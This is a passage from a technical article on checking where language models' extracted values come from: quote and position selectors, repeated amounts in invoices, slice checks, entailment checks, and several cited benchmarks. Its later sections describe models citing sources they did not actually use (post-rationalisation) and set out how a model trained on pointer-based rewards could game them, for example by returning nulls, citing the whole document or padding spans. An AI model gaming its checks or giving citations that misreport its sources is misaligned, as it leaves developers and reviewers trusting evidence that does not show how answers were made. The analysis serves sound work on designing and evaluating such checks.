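A longer quote often removes the need to count occurrences. "500" and "€500" each occur twice in the invoice, but "Fee: €500" occurs once, at [15,24). "500" starts six characters into that quote, so its own span starts at 15 + 6 = 21. The developer only has to ask the model to include in the quote the label that identifies the value.

The standard for annotating web pages has a format for this. W3C calls it a text quote selector, and it stores the selected text along with the text just before and after it:

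```json
{
  "type": "TextQuoteSelector",
  "exact": "500",
  "prefix": "Fee: €",
  "suffix": "."
}
```

This keeps the value and its context apart, so a program can highlight just the amount.

An early draft did not specify what should happen if the text still matches in several places. Sanderson (2015), in *Clarify TextQuoteSelector without prefix/suffix*, proposed that the selector should select every match, and that anyone who wants a particular one should store more context. Schepers (2015) agreed, and added that selectors could be combined, with a position used to narrow a quote to one instance. The published standard follows Sanderson's proposal, so a program should treat all remaining matches as selected. That is reasonable for a comment on a misspelled word, but in the invoice, a selector for the fee without a prefix would also select the deposit as evidence.

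W3C also defines a text position selector, made up of a start and an end offset. It picks out one occurrence and copies no text, which helps when the text is under copyright, but W3C warns in the standard that it is "very brittle" when the document changes. The two selectors complement each other because the offsets distinguish the two amounts, while the quote and its context let a program detect offset drift and find the passage again.

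The standard also allows chains, in which one selector picks a passage and a second searches only within it. An accounts program could first select "Fee: €500" and then "500" inside it. Searching for a value within the sentence a citation covers works the same way.

Context helps less in tables, where the label may be far from the value. After text extraction, part of an invoice might look like this:

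```
Item      Deposit   Fee
Room 1    500       500
```

If a table row lists the same amount as the deposit and then as the fee, a quote of the whole row contains both. A developer can have the model quote the row and give the occurrence within it, which is much easier than counting occurrences through the whole document. If a contract says "The fee is €500." under both Schedule A and Schedule B, the quote has to start at the schedule heading to show which clause is meant, and a longer quote gives the model more text to miscopy.

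### Labels in the text, and rough positions

If every word in the input has its own number, the two amounts no longer look the same to the model. Semin and colleagues describe a version by Ramponi and colleagues that numbers words instead of characters. The invoice would become:

```
[1]Deposit: [2]€500. [3]Fee: [4]€500.
```

If each word in the source text is numbered, the model can answer 4 for the fee, and a program looks up word 4. Numbered lines and tags such as "s1" and "s2" do the same for larger units. All of these methods fail if the model picks the wrong label, but they don't require it to count, and the order of the fields in the schema no longer matters.

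Tagging also distinguishes repeated strings, because the markers go around only one of them. If the model's copy of the text isn't exact, the position shifts, so Semin and colleagues' program treats the tagged position as an estimate. It strips the tags, counts the characters before the tagged string and looks for the string at that position in the source text. If the string isn't there, the program takes the nearest occurrence.

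Suppose the model drops both euro signs and writes "Deposit: 500. Fee: " before the tagged "500". That text is 19 characters long, so the tagged string's offsets are [19,22), but the invoice has " €5" there. In the invoice, "500" starts at 10 and 21, which are 9 and 2 characters away from 19, so the program chooses the closer one, [21,24).

The same method could make use of the inaccurate offsets that models state. The model gives a quote and a rough start, and the program picks the closest match. With d characters between the starts of the correct occurrence and its nearest neighbour, the choice is right whenever

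```
|stated start − true start| < d / 2
```

In the invoice, the two amounts are 11 characters apart (d = 11), so the method still selects the right occurrence if the model's offset is wrong by up to five characters. In a contract where the amounts are pages apart, the offset could be wrong by hundreds of characters without changing the result. In a table, the amounts may be only a few characters apart, and the method is no more reliable than the model's own counting.

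### How often do values repeat?

Semin and colleagues built an artificial task because, they say, repeated spans are "relatively rare" in real ones. They give no figure for this, but the claim fits their results on names, where the inputs are short and an occurrence number made little difference.

Repetition can be common in longer texts, as the 32% of collisions in the port's named-entity benchmark show. It also occurs in question answering, where several datasets supply the answer as a string without its position. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports averages of between 1.8 and 6.7 matching spans per question in four such datasets.

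None of these figures comes from invoices, contracts or clinical notes, but values probably repeat in all three. An invoice with a single item often shows the same amount as price, subtotal and total, a contract repeats its dates and party names, and a clinical note may list a drug's dose both on admission and at discharge. The rate of repetition will depend on the template and the field. Developers can measure it on their own documents by counting how many times each correct value occurs in the source text, after removing accidental matches.

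### Training when only the answer string is known

Researchers had to choose among occurrences of a string even before language models were used to fill in records. *SQuAD* avoided the problem because its data includes each answer's start position. For many other datasets, people collected the questions and answers first and looked for documents later. A program can then find every span that matches the answer, but matching alone can't determine which span answers the question.

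Min and colleagues give the question "Which composer did pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" and a document that contains "Robert Schumann" six times. One mention is about his music, and another is about an episode of *Seinfeld*. Only the fourth, which names him as Clara Schumann's husband, answers the question.

They compared three ways to train a model that predicts start and end positions. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the matching spans in the order of the text, and P(z) the probability that the model gives to a span. Training reduces one of these quantities:

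```
first match only:   −log P(z₁)
sum over matches:   −log ( P(z₁) + … + P(zₙ) )
best match only:    −log max P(zᵢ)
```

Suppose the field to extract from the invoice is the fee, and the model currently gives the deposit's "500" a probability of 0.2 and the fee's "500" a probability of 0.3. The first method trains the model towards the deposit, which is wrong. The second raises both probabilities, weighting the deposit by 0.2/0.5 = 40% and the fee by 0.3/0.5 = 60%, so much of the training still supports the wrong occurrence. The third, which Min and colleagues call hard EM, puts all the weight on the fee because it already has the higher probability. If the deposit had the higher probability, hard EM would strengthen that mistake. To reduce this risk, Min and colleagues mixed the second method into the training.

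The table shows the results on the test sets. The scores measure agreement with the answer text in different ways, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Matching spans, average (median) | First match | Sum | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.7 (2) | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.3 (5) | 57.4 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| TriviaQA-open | 6.7 (4) | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
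| Natural Questions-open | 1.8 (1) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |

The best-match method scored highest on all four, by 1.4 to 2.8 points over the better of the other two. Bad candidates also affected it less. When Min and colleagues loosened the matching on NarrativeQA, which raised the average number of candidate spans from 4.3 to 7.1, the score for the sum fell by almost 5 points and the score for the best match fell by less than 1.

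Using the first match worked surprisingly well, and Min and colleagues suspect this is because answers tend to appear early in these texts. That isn't true of invoices, where which "500" comes first depends only on the order in which the supplier listed the items.

Scores based on the answer text don't measure whether the model selected the right mention, so Min and colleagues checked 50 NarrativeQA examples by hand. When the answer was correct, the model had selected the right mention 98% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a question about a story usually gives more clues about which mention is meant than a field name like "fee" does.

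The same problem arises with invoices. *CloudScan* (2017) describes a system that learns from invoices whose fields users have checked and corrected. Users can type corrections directly, so the finished record may not show where a value came from. The system labels each short word sequence in the PDF whose parsed text equals a field's value, and a sequence that matches several fields gets all their labels. In the running example, each amount would be labelled as both deposit and fee, and nothing in the training data would show which was which.

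### When several occurrences are right

So far, one occurrence has been right and the others wrong. A document can also state the same fact twice:

```
Deposit: €500. Fee: €500. Please pay the fee of €500 by Friday.
```

The fee's amount now appears at both [21,24) and [49,52), and either span is good evidence. If the gold data contains only [21,24), a model that returns [49,52) gets an overlap score of 0, the same as a model that returns the deposit's span.

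The solution is to store a set of accepted spans for each field and score a pointer against the closest one. With G as the accepted set and p as the model's span,

```
score(p) = the highest overlap score between p and any span in G
```

For the fee, G = {[21,24), [49,52)}. A pointer to either amount scores 1, and a pointer to the deposit at [10,13) scores 0.

Building G takes some judgement, because a program can find all the matches but can't determine which ones support the field. *BoundingDocs* (Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues, 2025) presents a large dataset of questions about business documents. It combines ten existing datasets, some of which gave a field's value but not its place on the page. The answers have positions on the page image instead of character offsets, but the matching problem is the same. To locate an answer, a program scores each line of OCR text by the number of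 elements it shares with the answer, divided by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. If the score passes a threshold, the program looks for the answer's words in that line. When it finds the answer in several places, it accepts them all.

This avoids penalising a model for choosing a different but equally good mention, but, as Giovannini and colleagues acknowledge, it can also accept the same text in an unrelated context. For the invoice, it could accept the deposit's "500" as evidence for the fee, so a test with such data would not detect swapped pointers. The line comparison may also exclude good evidence. If it counts words, a one-word answer in a ten-word line scores at most 1/10, so an amount in a full sentence could fall below the threshold while the same amount alone in a table cell passes.

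Some values, such as the total of the deposit and the fee, need several spans together rather than any one of several alternatives. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (2025) tests whether models that read page images can locate their answers. It uses *BoundingDocs* but keeps only questions whose answer lies in a single box. It notes that several regions may contribute to an answer and that single-box annotations can't evaluate such cases properly.

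Gold data can represent both situations as a list of alternatives, each of which contains all the spans it needs:

```
fee:     {[21,24)}            or  {[49,52)}
total:   {[10,13), [21,24)}   or  {[10,13), [49,52)}
```

A program can list every occurrence of a value, so annotators only have to mark the ones that support the field. With two or three candidates per value, this takes much less time than searching the document by hand.

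## What does checking offsets catch that a substring search misses?

On its own, a slice check catches only wrong offsets that a substring search would miss. It can't reliably catch an invented value that happens to occur in the source text, because some offsets for that value will pass. Location becomes useful when a program or a person compares it with something else, such as the label beside the value, the expected table cell or a gold span.

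### Why a correct slice proves so little

Let s be the source text and v a value of m characters, where m is at least 1. Then

```
v passes a substring search  ⇔  v passes the slice check for some offsets [a, a+m)
```

If the search finds v, it finds it at some start a, so the text from a to a+m is v and these offsets pass. Conversely, if some offsets pass the slice check, the text between them is v, so v occurs in s and the search will find it. (Both checks have to compare text in the same way. If only the search ignores capital letters, "fee" passes the search but not the slice check.)

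If a value passes the search, the slice check therefore rejects it only when the stated offsets are wrong. Suppose an invoice reads "Deposit: €500." and mentions no fee, but the model returns a fee of "500". The search accepts the made-up fee, and so does the slice check if the model gives the offsets [10,13). If the model miscounts and gives [11,14), the slice is "00." and the check rejects the fee. The same miscount would also make the check reject the correct deposit.

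If a program computes the offsets by searching for the value, the slice check and the substring search must give the same result until something changes the text or the offsets. The slice check is then a good test for offset drift, but it provides no new evidence about the value.

A correct offset does contain some extra information when the value repeats. If a value occurs k times and each occurrence is equally likely to be the right one, then

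```
information added by a correct offset = log2 k bits
```

The "500" in the running example occurs twice, so the offset adds one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, which here is whether the value is the fee or the deposit. A value that occurs eight times needs three bits, and a value that occurs once needs none. The offset adds less if one occurrence is more likely to be right than the others. If the first of two occurrences is right 90% of the time, the offset adds only 0.47 bits on average.

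The slice check can't use this information. All k slices equal the value, so the check gives the same result for each of them.

### What wrong offsets cost

The slice check can reject correct values when the model writes its own offsets. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 extracted values, 980 are correct and appear in the text, while the model made up the other 20, which don't appear in it. The model gives the right offsets for 70% of the 980.

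| | Substring search | Slice check on the model's offsets | Slice check on computed offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions rejected | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct values rejected | 0 | 294 | 0 |
| Values accepted | 980 | 686 | 980 |

The stricter check rejects 314 values to catch the same 20 invented values, so a reviewer would find about one invented value in every 16 rejected.

Suppose that 10 of the 980 values are wrong even though they occur in the text, perhaps because the model copied a deposit into the fee field. If their offsets are as accurate as the others, 7 of the 10 pass the slice check, along with 679 of the 970 correct values. The share of wrong values among those accepted stays at 1.02% (10 of 980 before the check, 7 of 686 after it).

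The share would fall only if the model miscounts more often when the value is wrong, which is conceivable because a model that made up a value had no passage to count from. If the model gave correct offsets for only 4 of the 10, the share would fall to 0.59%, but the developer would still lose 291 correct values to remove 6 wrong ones.

It makes more sense to treat a failed slice check as a reason to repair the offsets. If the value occurs once, a program can replace the wrong offsets with the right ones. If it occurs several times, the program needs one of the methods for choosing an occurrence. If it doesn't occur, a substring search would have rejected it anyway.

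### Rules about where a value may stand

A location rule can catch the swapped pointers that both checks accept. This function finds the last label before a given offset:

```python
def nearest_label(source, start, labels):
    found = [(source.rfind(x, 0, start), x) for x in labels]
    position, label = max(found)
    return label if position >= 0 else None
```

In the invoice `Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.`, the label before offset 21 is "Fee" and the label before offset 10 is "Deposit". If a record gives the fee's offsets as [10,13), a program can reject them because the label doesn't match the field.

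The rule works only where labels come directly before their values. In a table with the headings "Deposit" and "Fee" above two amounts, the last label before either amount is "Fee", so the rule would reject a correct deposit. For tables, the program has to match each offset to its column, so it must keep the cell boundaries when it extracts the text.

*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that reads web pages to find out which hospitals use which software. One of the system's 14 automatic checks applies a simpler location rule, rejecting a name that appears only inside a link's address. If "Acme" occurs only in `example.com/acme-demo`, a search of the page that ignores capitalization finds it, although the visible text never mentions the company.

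A program can also apply such rules without offsets. If the model quotes "Fee: €500", the program can look for the label inside the quote and use a plain search to confirm that the quote appears in the source. An offset helps when the quote is too short to include the label, because the program can use it to find the neighbouring words. It also helps when the whole quote appears more than once, as in the contract with two schedules, because the program needs a position to determine which heading applies.

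One study suggests how often a real number ends up in the wrong field. In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract names, physical properties and other facts about molecules from 100 chemistry articles, and checked each extracted item against the full text of its article. Of 235 numbers, 216 appeared verbatim, and another 15 were in the article but had been extracted under the wrong schema key. So about 6% of the numbers were real but in the wrong field, and a search for the number alone would have accepted them.

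Correct offsets for those 15 numbers would have passed the slice check too. A program could have used the offsets to read the nearby words and reject, for example, a melting point next to the word "yield". The rate might be higher than 6%, because Guan and colleagues describe only a test for verbatim occurrence, which a number in the wrong field can pass.

### Values that a search can't find

In the same results, only 320 of the 393 compound names in *VERDICT* appeared verbatim. Most of the other 73 were normalised forms or expanded abbreviations, so a substring search would have rejected many correct names.

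As with dates, the program has to check the original wording and then its conversion. Suppose a test report gives a limit of 637.7 m/s² and the schema asks for it in g, the acceleration due to gravity. The right value is 65, because 637.7 divided by 9.81 is 65.005 and the source isn't precise enough to justify the extra digits. A search for "65" fails, but a program that has the span of "637.7 m/s²" can repeat the division and accept the value.

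The reverse error also occurs. A model may copy 637.7 and label it as g, which is almost ten times too high. The number is in the text, so both a search and a slice check succeed, and only comparing the units reveals the mistake. Here too, a quote that includes the unit is enough, and the program can compute the offsets afterwards if a reviewer needs them.

The supporting text may be harder to find in the article than the value. Guan and colleagues also scored 653 pieces of supporting text by the share of their eight-word runs that occurred in the article. Only 325 scored above 80%, and 115 shared no eight-word run with the article. Small changes can lower the score sharply, since altering one word in the middle of a 20-word snippet breaks 8 of its 13 runs. Still, a program that searched for the 115 snippets as exact quotes would find few of them and could flag the rest for review.

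### Quotes and cells in a satellite test

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these errors in one project. Engineers had shaken the two folded solar wings of a satellite at a range of frequencies. They had to reduce the shaking at frequencies where a wing's response would exceed 65 g. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read the Chinese test records and fill in 76 fields. A conventional program then used those fields to calculate the frequencies at which to reduce the shaking.

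The records state the 65 g response limit but give no number for the level at which a test must be aborted. Qwen-plus still entered 65 g as the abort limit in all five versions of the records. That reading is plausible because points that reached their limit had triggered emergency stops, but the field should have been null.

Wu and colleagues then asked for a verbatim quote with every value. The false abort limit disappeared from three of the five versions and stayed in two. A first check, which they call V1, tested whether the quote occurred in the records and agreed with the value in its numbers and units. It accepted the 65 g because the quoted sentence was genuine and contained that figure. A second check, V2, added wording rules for particular fields. It removed the value because the quote for an abort limit had to mention aborting. (Wu and colleagues settled these rules after looking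 at the errors, so the rules may do less well on new records.)

The checks also removed correct values, which made up 53 of the 61 fields that V2 set to null. The models had often abbreviated their quotes or left out the part that contained the value. Three of the ten outputs account for 46 of the 53, so the problem depended heavily on the model and the layout of the text.

Two repairs helped. The first accepts a quote with an ellipsis if its fragments all occur verbatim and in the right order. The second asks the model again for required fields whose quotes fail, and shows it only the relevant part of the records. A strict policy stops the analysis if either the quote check or a comparison between the two models fails. With both repairs, the number of correct configurations stopped under this policy fell from five to one.

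Checking quotes can miss omissions. Wu and colleagues planted 16 errors in fields that the calculation uses and kept the original quotes. Two of these errors got through under a lenient policy, which accepts a field if either its quote passes or a second model agrees. One left out an entire axis of vibration, and the other listed only one of two aborted runs. Everything that remained in these lists was true and had a genuine quote, so only the comparison with the second model revealed the omissions.

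In the last test, two models each wrote a short summary of the final results table. A program identified the wing, axis and quantity each number referred to and compared the number with the matching table cell. All 36 numbers were correct in both models' summaries. Wu and colleagues then made 30 altered versions of each summary by swapping numbers between cells. The cell-by-cell check caught all of them, while checking only whether each number appeared somewhere in the table caught none.

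Their system used quotes and cells rather than character offsets, so how offsets would have affected each result is a matter of inference:

| Result | What an offset would have changed |
|---|---|
| 65 g entered as the abort limit | Nothing, because the quote was already genuine, and V2's test for abort wording needs only the quote, not its position |
| 53 correct values removed | Possibly some of them, if a program had used the position of a partial quote to read the missing words around it |
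| Missing axis and missing run | Nothing in a slice check, because an absent item has no offset to test |
| 30 swapped numbers per summary | Nothing in a slice check. An offset into the table would help only if a program also compared its row and column with the claim |

Offsets could in principle also help catch omissions, but quotes located by a search would work equally well. If a table lists three axes and the pointers cover only two rows, a program could flag the third, though it would need a rule for which rows should have a pointer.

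### Comparing pointers with gold spans

Gold spans allow the most direct test of location, because they record where the evidence is. The July 2026 *ExtractBench* (unrelated to Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents. It scored their values on all the documents and their pointers on some. The table shows F1 in percent for the six systems that returned locations.

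| System | Correct value | Correct value and page | Correct value and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 89.5 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 86.8 | 64.2 | 40.4 |
| Extend Max Context | 86.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Datalab | 64.5 | 48.5 | 2.0 |

The pointers here are boxes on the page image. A field earns credit in the last column only if its value is correct and the system's box has an overlap score of at least 0.5 with an accepted box on the right page. The accepted boxes fit tightly around a word or a few neighbouring words. If a field has several good locations, any of them counts.

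The best system's scores of 95.6 and 46.4 cover different documents, so we can't subtract them to conclude that it points to the wrong place for about half of its values. The benchmark scores values on all 370 documents but locations only on those with verified boxes, and 237 documents have boxes for their values. Comparing the page and word columns is fairer, because both require a correct value and both use documents with verified locations. For the best system, those columns differ by 38.5 points.

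Even these 38.5 points include pointers that a reviewer might accept. If the gold span in the running example is "500" at [21,24) and a system returns "Fee: €500" at [15,24), the two share three of nine characters, so the overlap score is 0.33. The pointer fails, although it includes the label that shows why the value is right. The pointer "€500" would score 0.75 and pass. Boxes of equal height would have the same ratios if all characters had the same width. A system that marks whole lines or table cells can therefore score very low without pointing to the wrong evidence, which may explain some of Datalab's drop from 48.5 to 2.0.

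Document type probably matters as well. The best system scored 43.7 at word level on documents of up to ten pages and 54.7 on those with more than fifty. Many of the short documents are scanned forms, while the long ones include computer-generated lists with clean text.

The eight systems not in the table score zero on location because they don't return boxes by default. They include general models from OpenAI and Google and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Their zeros don't measure how well they could locate a value if a developer asked them to.

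Employees of LlamaIndex, which sells the top-ranked product, created the benchmark. They published the data and the scoring code, so others can repeat the test, but some of their choices could favour certain systems. For the scanned forms, for example, one extraction system proposed each box before a person accepted or changed it. A competitor that draws its boxes differently might lose points for that alone.

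Despite these reservations, the results suggest that systems often extract the right value from the right page without marking the exact words. A substring search can't detect this because the value is in the document. A developer can measure the problem on a sample of documents with gold spans, but new documents don't have gold spans.

### Occurrence and support

The grounding rule that Zhu and colleagues set for *BatteryLake* requires a quote to occur in the source and to entail the value. These are separate conditions, as four possible quotes for a fee of €500 show:

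| Quote | Occurs in the invoice | Supports the fee, if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| `Fee: €500` | yes | yes |
| `Deposit: €500` | yes | no |
| `The fee is €500` | no | yes |
| `The deposit is €500` | no | no |

A string check can distinguish the first two rows from the last two, but not the first row from the second, however exact the offsets are.

*TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments that extracts facts from research papers. When the assistant can locate a quotation, it stores the matching source text with its character offsets. The paper warns that a located quotation "may still be assigned to the wrong field or material", so human reviewers separately judge whether it supports the extracted fact.

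The reviewers examined 268 facts that the extracting model had marked as supported. They judged 186 correct, with a sound citation. Another 27 had the right value but a defective citation, such as one that named the wrong part of the paper or joined separate fragments. The remaining 55 were in the wrong field, too vague or unsupported by their quote. Because the reviewers looked first at facts the software had flagged, these figures don't estimate the accuracy of the whole collection.

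The automatic location check flagged 36 facts whose quotes the program couldn't find. The reviewers had rejected 30 of them, so a flag was a good warning sign. But the check caught only 19 of the 41 citation defects the reviewers had identified. The program had since repaired 16 of the other 22 by finding proper source text.

Jacobson and colleagues later changed the prompt to require a short exact quote for every fact and to record which material the fact was about. The program could then locate 852 of 860 quotations. In a random sample of 59 facts, 56 were correct and soundly cited. One of the three faults was a misread decimal point in the source text, and the other two were values in the wrong field, such as an applied strain stored as the form of the sample. A location check would have caught little at this point, and it would have missed the values in the wrong fields.

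### What a test of entailment adds

An entailment check tests whether a passage justifies a value, so it can reject the second row of the table above. Another language model usually does the checking, and it also makes errors. When Jacobson and colleagues had their extraction model judge its own facts, it flagged 32 of 69 wrong values (46%) and 30 of 224 correct facts, so nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. They use the check to decide what people should review first.

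Using a different model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) compared a small inference model and a larger prompted model with human labels on 56 claim-evidence pairs, and each agreed with the labels 84% of the time. The sample is small and the subject is very different from invoices, but the result fits the *SafePassage* tests, where a ready-made inference model missed most of the unsafe extractions until it was trained on labelled examples.

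The check also depends on what the judge reads. A judge that sees only the slice "500" can't tell that a fee is €500, so the passage has to include the label and sometimes a heading further up. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, a panel of models casts five votes on each of nine yes-or-no criteria, and a criterion passes if at least half the votes are yes. The panel reads the section of the page that best matches the quote, up to 6,000 characters. If the quote doesn't name both the hospital and the product, an earlier step works out who "we" refers to.

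That step also runs whenever the program has repaired a quote, which happens for about one quote in eleven. If at least 75% of the quote's characters match the page but not as one continuous run, the program replaces the quote with the page's text from the first matching piece to the last. The new quote will pass any slice check, but it may contain words that the model left out, which is a good reason to check its meaning again.

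*VERGE* (2026) uses a similar sequence to look for symptoms of colorectal cancer in younger adults' clinical notes. The first layer grades how closely the evidence matches the note, and the second checks whether the claim is clinically valid. For family history, the second layer also checks which relative had the disease and whether it was the right cancer. A note that a patient's uncle had lung cancer contains the word "cancer" at a definite position, but it doesn't support a family history of colorectal cancer.

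*VERGE* also checks the model's claims that a symptom is absent. It looks for evidence that the patient has the symptom and sends the claim back if it finds any. This can catch an omission that no test of the model's own quotes would reveal, but it requires another search of the note.

### Pointers for human reviewers

People can judge directly whether the text supports a value, and a pointer saves them some of the searching. In *BatteryLake*, a person almost always reviews the fields that identify a battery, such as its chemistry. The reviewer sees the value, its evidence and a confidence score, and can edit the value. A reviewer who followed the swapped fee pointer in the invoice would probably notice the word "Deposit" at once.

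The saving depends on how often the value repeats and how accurate the pointers are. Suppose a value occurs k times, one occurrence supports the field, and it is equally likely to be any of them. If the pointer is right with probability p and otherwise leads to one of the other occurrences, the average number of places a reviewer has to read is

```
without a pointer:  (k + 1) / 2
with a pointer:     1 + (1 − p) · k / 2
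```

For a price that occurs 19 times, a reviewer reads 10 places on average without a pointer and 3.9 with pointers that are right 70% of the time. For an amount that occurs twice, the averages are 1.5 and 1.3. These figures only count places to read, and none of the studies here timed reviewers with and without pointers. A highlighted amount might also tempt a hurried reviewer to approve it without reading the label.

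*ExtractBench* points out that a reviewer given only a page number still has to find the value among similar candidates on the page. If the value occurs only once in the document, a viewer's search box will find it as well as a stored offset would, unless the document writes the value differently. For example, a reviewer checking a limit of 65 g wouldn't know to search for 637.7 m/s², the figure in the report.

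## Can a model pass the check without relying on the passage it points to?

A model can pass the check without relying on the passage, as in the earlier example where it guesses the fee and then attaches a pointer to the right amount. The problem grows when developers use the check as a reward in training, because training reinforces any answer that passes, including some that require no understanding of the document.

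### Do citations show what a model used?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a source that agrees. To test for it, they had Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, answer each question from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase it had cited, added it to a different passage and reran the question.

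The added phrase contains no new facts, so a model that relied on the original passage should not cite the altered one. Yet Command R+ cited a random passage with the added phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. A model that already cites a passage for one sentence will usually keep citing it, so a raw count for such passages is weak evidence that the planted words had an effect. That count was 79 to 90% with the planted words and 100% in the control. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may therefore be too high. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control was zero, and the citation followed the planted words for 9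 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web texts.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. A slice check on those four words would accept the new citation because the summary contains them. The case also illustrates the main objection to the test. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, so citing any passage with the right words could count as following the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and haven't checked how many cases it explains.

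Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model has used the passages if it reports the false value, and has relied on memory if it repeats the original. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share of claims from memory, at 15.7%, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest, at 1.2%. Among the five Qwen2.5 models, the share rose to 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

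These rates depend on the edit. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test didn't edit the titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and the test counted a model that took 2016 from the title as relying on memory. Fixing this roughly halved the rates. The models are also small by late 2026 standards, so the figures are poor estimates for today's leading models.

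An entailment model couldn't tell claims made from memory from the others, even when it read only the cited passage. No passage agreed with the remembered answers after the edit, so this result can't be explained by Abbas and colleagues' account that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, though that may be true in ordinary use. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases from memory and in 96.5% of the others, so a plain substring search would have caught all 35 with few false alarms.

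In ordinary documents the search loses this advantage. When memory and document agree, the remembered value is in the text and passes.

A developer can run the same kind of test on an extraction system. For the invoice, it takes one edit:

```
Deposit: €500. Fee: €540.
```

Suppose an invoice lists a fee and a deposit of 500 each, and we change the fee to 540. If the model then returns 540 for the fee, its answer depends on that amount. If it still returns 500, it has copied the deposit or guessed, which we couldn't have detected on the original invoice because the two amounts were the same. The edit has to change the fee everywhere it appears, along with any total calculated from it.

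Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2% of the claims it could answer without passages, and for 2.9% of the others. A model is very unlikely to have memorised the fee on a new invoice, so guessing is probably the greater risk there. Memory may matter more for a well-known supplier's address or a standard tax rate.

Reliance on memory is harder to detect without an edit. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, and the best ones measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value. But at every setting, fewer than half of the claims these methods flagged came from memory. The signal mainly shows which facts a model has memorized, and the model may still have taken a memorized fact from the passage.

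### The cheapest answer that scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each of them. GRPO, a widely used method, then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely:

```
advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training on correct answers alone doesn't seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with such rewards. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them more often on the web texts. (The test would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points, but not one of 2 or 3.)

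A developer might therefore want to reward the pointer as well. Training may lead the model to whichever answer scores well with the least effort, so it is useful to work out that answer in advance. In the formulas below, s[a:b] is the text between the offsets, v is the value and q is the quote. The lowest-effort answers are derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

**Slice equality.**

```
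R = share of fields with s[a:b] = v
```

A model can pass the check by copying any string from the invoice and giving its correct offsets, even if the string has nothing to do with the field. It could return "D" at [0,1) for every field. If the schema requires a number, "500" at [10,13) passes for both the deposit and the fee, so the model only has to learn to find the first amount and count the characters before it. An empty value at [0,0) also passes, because the text at those offsets is empty too. If a program computes the offsets, the model is rewarded for any value that appears in the invoice.

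**Containment.**

```
R = share of fields where v occurs in s[a:b]
```

Here the model can give the whole document, [0,25), as evidence for every field. Any value that occurs in the invoice then passes, and the pointer is useless to a reviewer.

**Approximate matching.**

```
R = 1 if similarity(q, s[a:b]) ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0
```

The quote "Fee: €900" gets full marks because one wrong digit is within the tolerance. During training, the model therefore gets the same reward whether or not it copies the digit correctly. If the reward is the similarity itself, a wrong digit lowers the reward as much as a wrong space does.

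**A penalty for failed fields only.**

```
R = −(number of fields that fail the check)
```

The best possible score is 0, and a model can get it by returning null for every field. If a filled field passes with probability p, its expected score is −(1 − p), which is never higher than the 0 it would get for null.

**Overlap with a gold span.** The overlap score removes most of these shortcuts because it compares the pointer with the right place. For the fee, with the gold span [21,24):

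| Span | Text | Overlap score | Slice check against "500" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [21,24) | `500` | 3/3 = 1 | passes |
| [20,24) | `€500` | 3/4 = 0.75 | fails |
| [22,25) | `00.` | 2/4 = 0.5 | fails |
| [0,25) | the whole text | 3/25 = 0.12 | fails |
| [10,13) | `500` (the deposit) | 0 | passes |

A span covering the whole text still scores above zero, but in a contract of 10,000 characters it would score only 0.0003. Hedging with one span over both amounts, [10,24), scores 0.21, which is less than the 0.5 average from picking one of the two at random.

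A model can score higher by padding its spans to allow for miscounts. Suppose its start offset is equally likely to be anywhere from three characters too low to three too high. A span of exactly three characters then scores 0.34 on average, and a span with one extra character at each end scores 0.39, so training could teach the model to pad its spans instead of counting better. The score also ignores the extracted value, so a model could point to exactly the right characters and still return 450 for the fee.

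### When a miscount cancels a correct value

The opposite fault arises when a reward requires both a correct value and exact offsets. Suppose a model writes four answers for the fee:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
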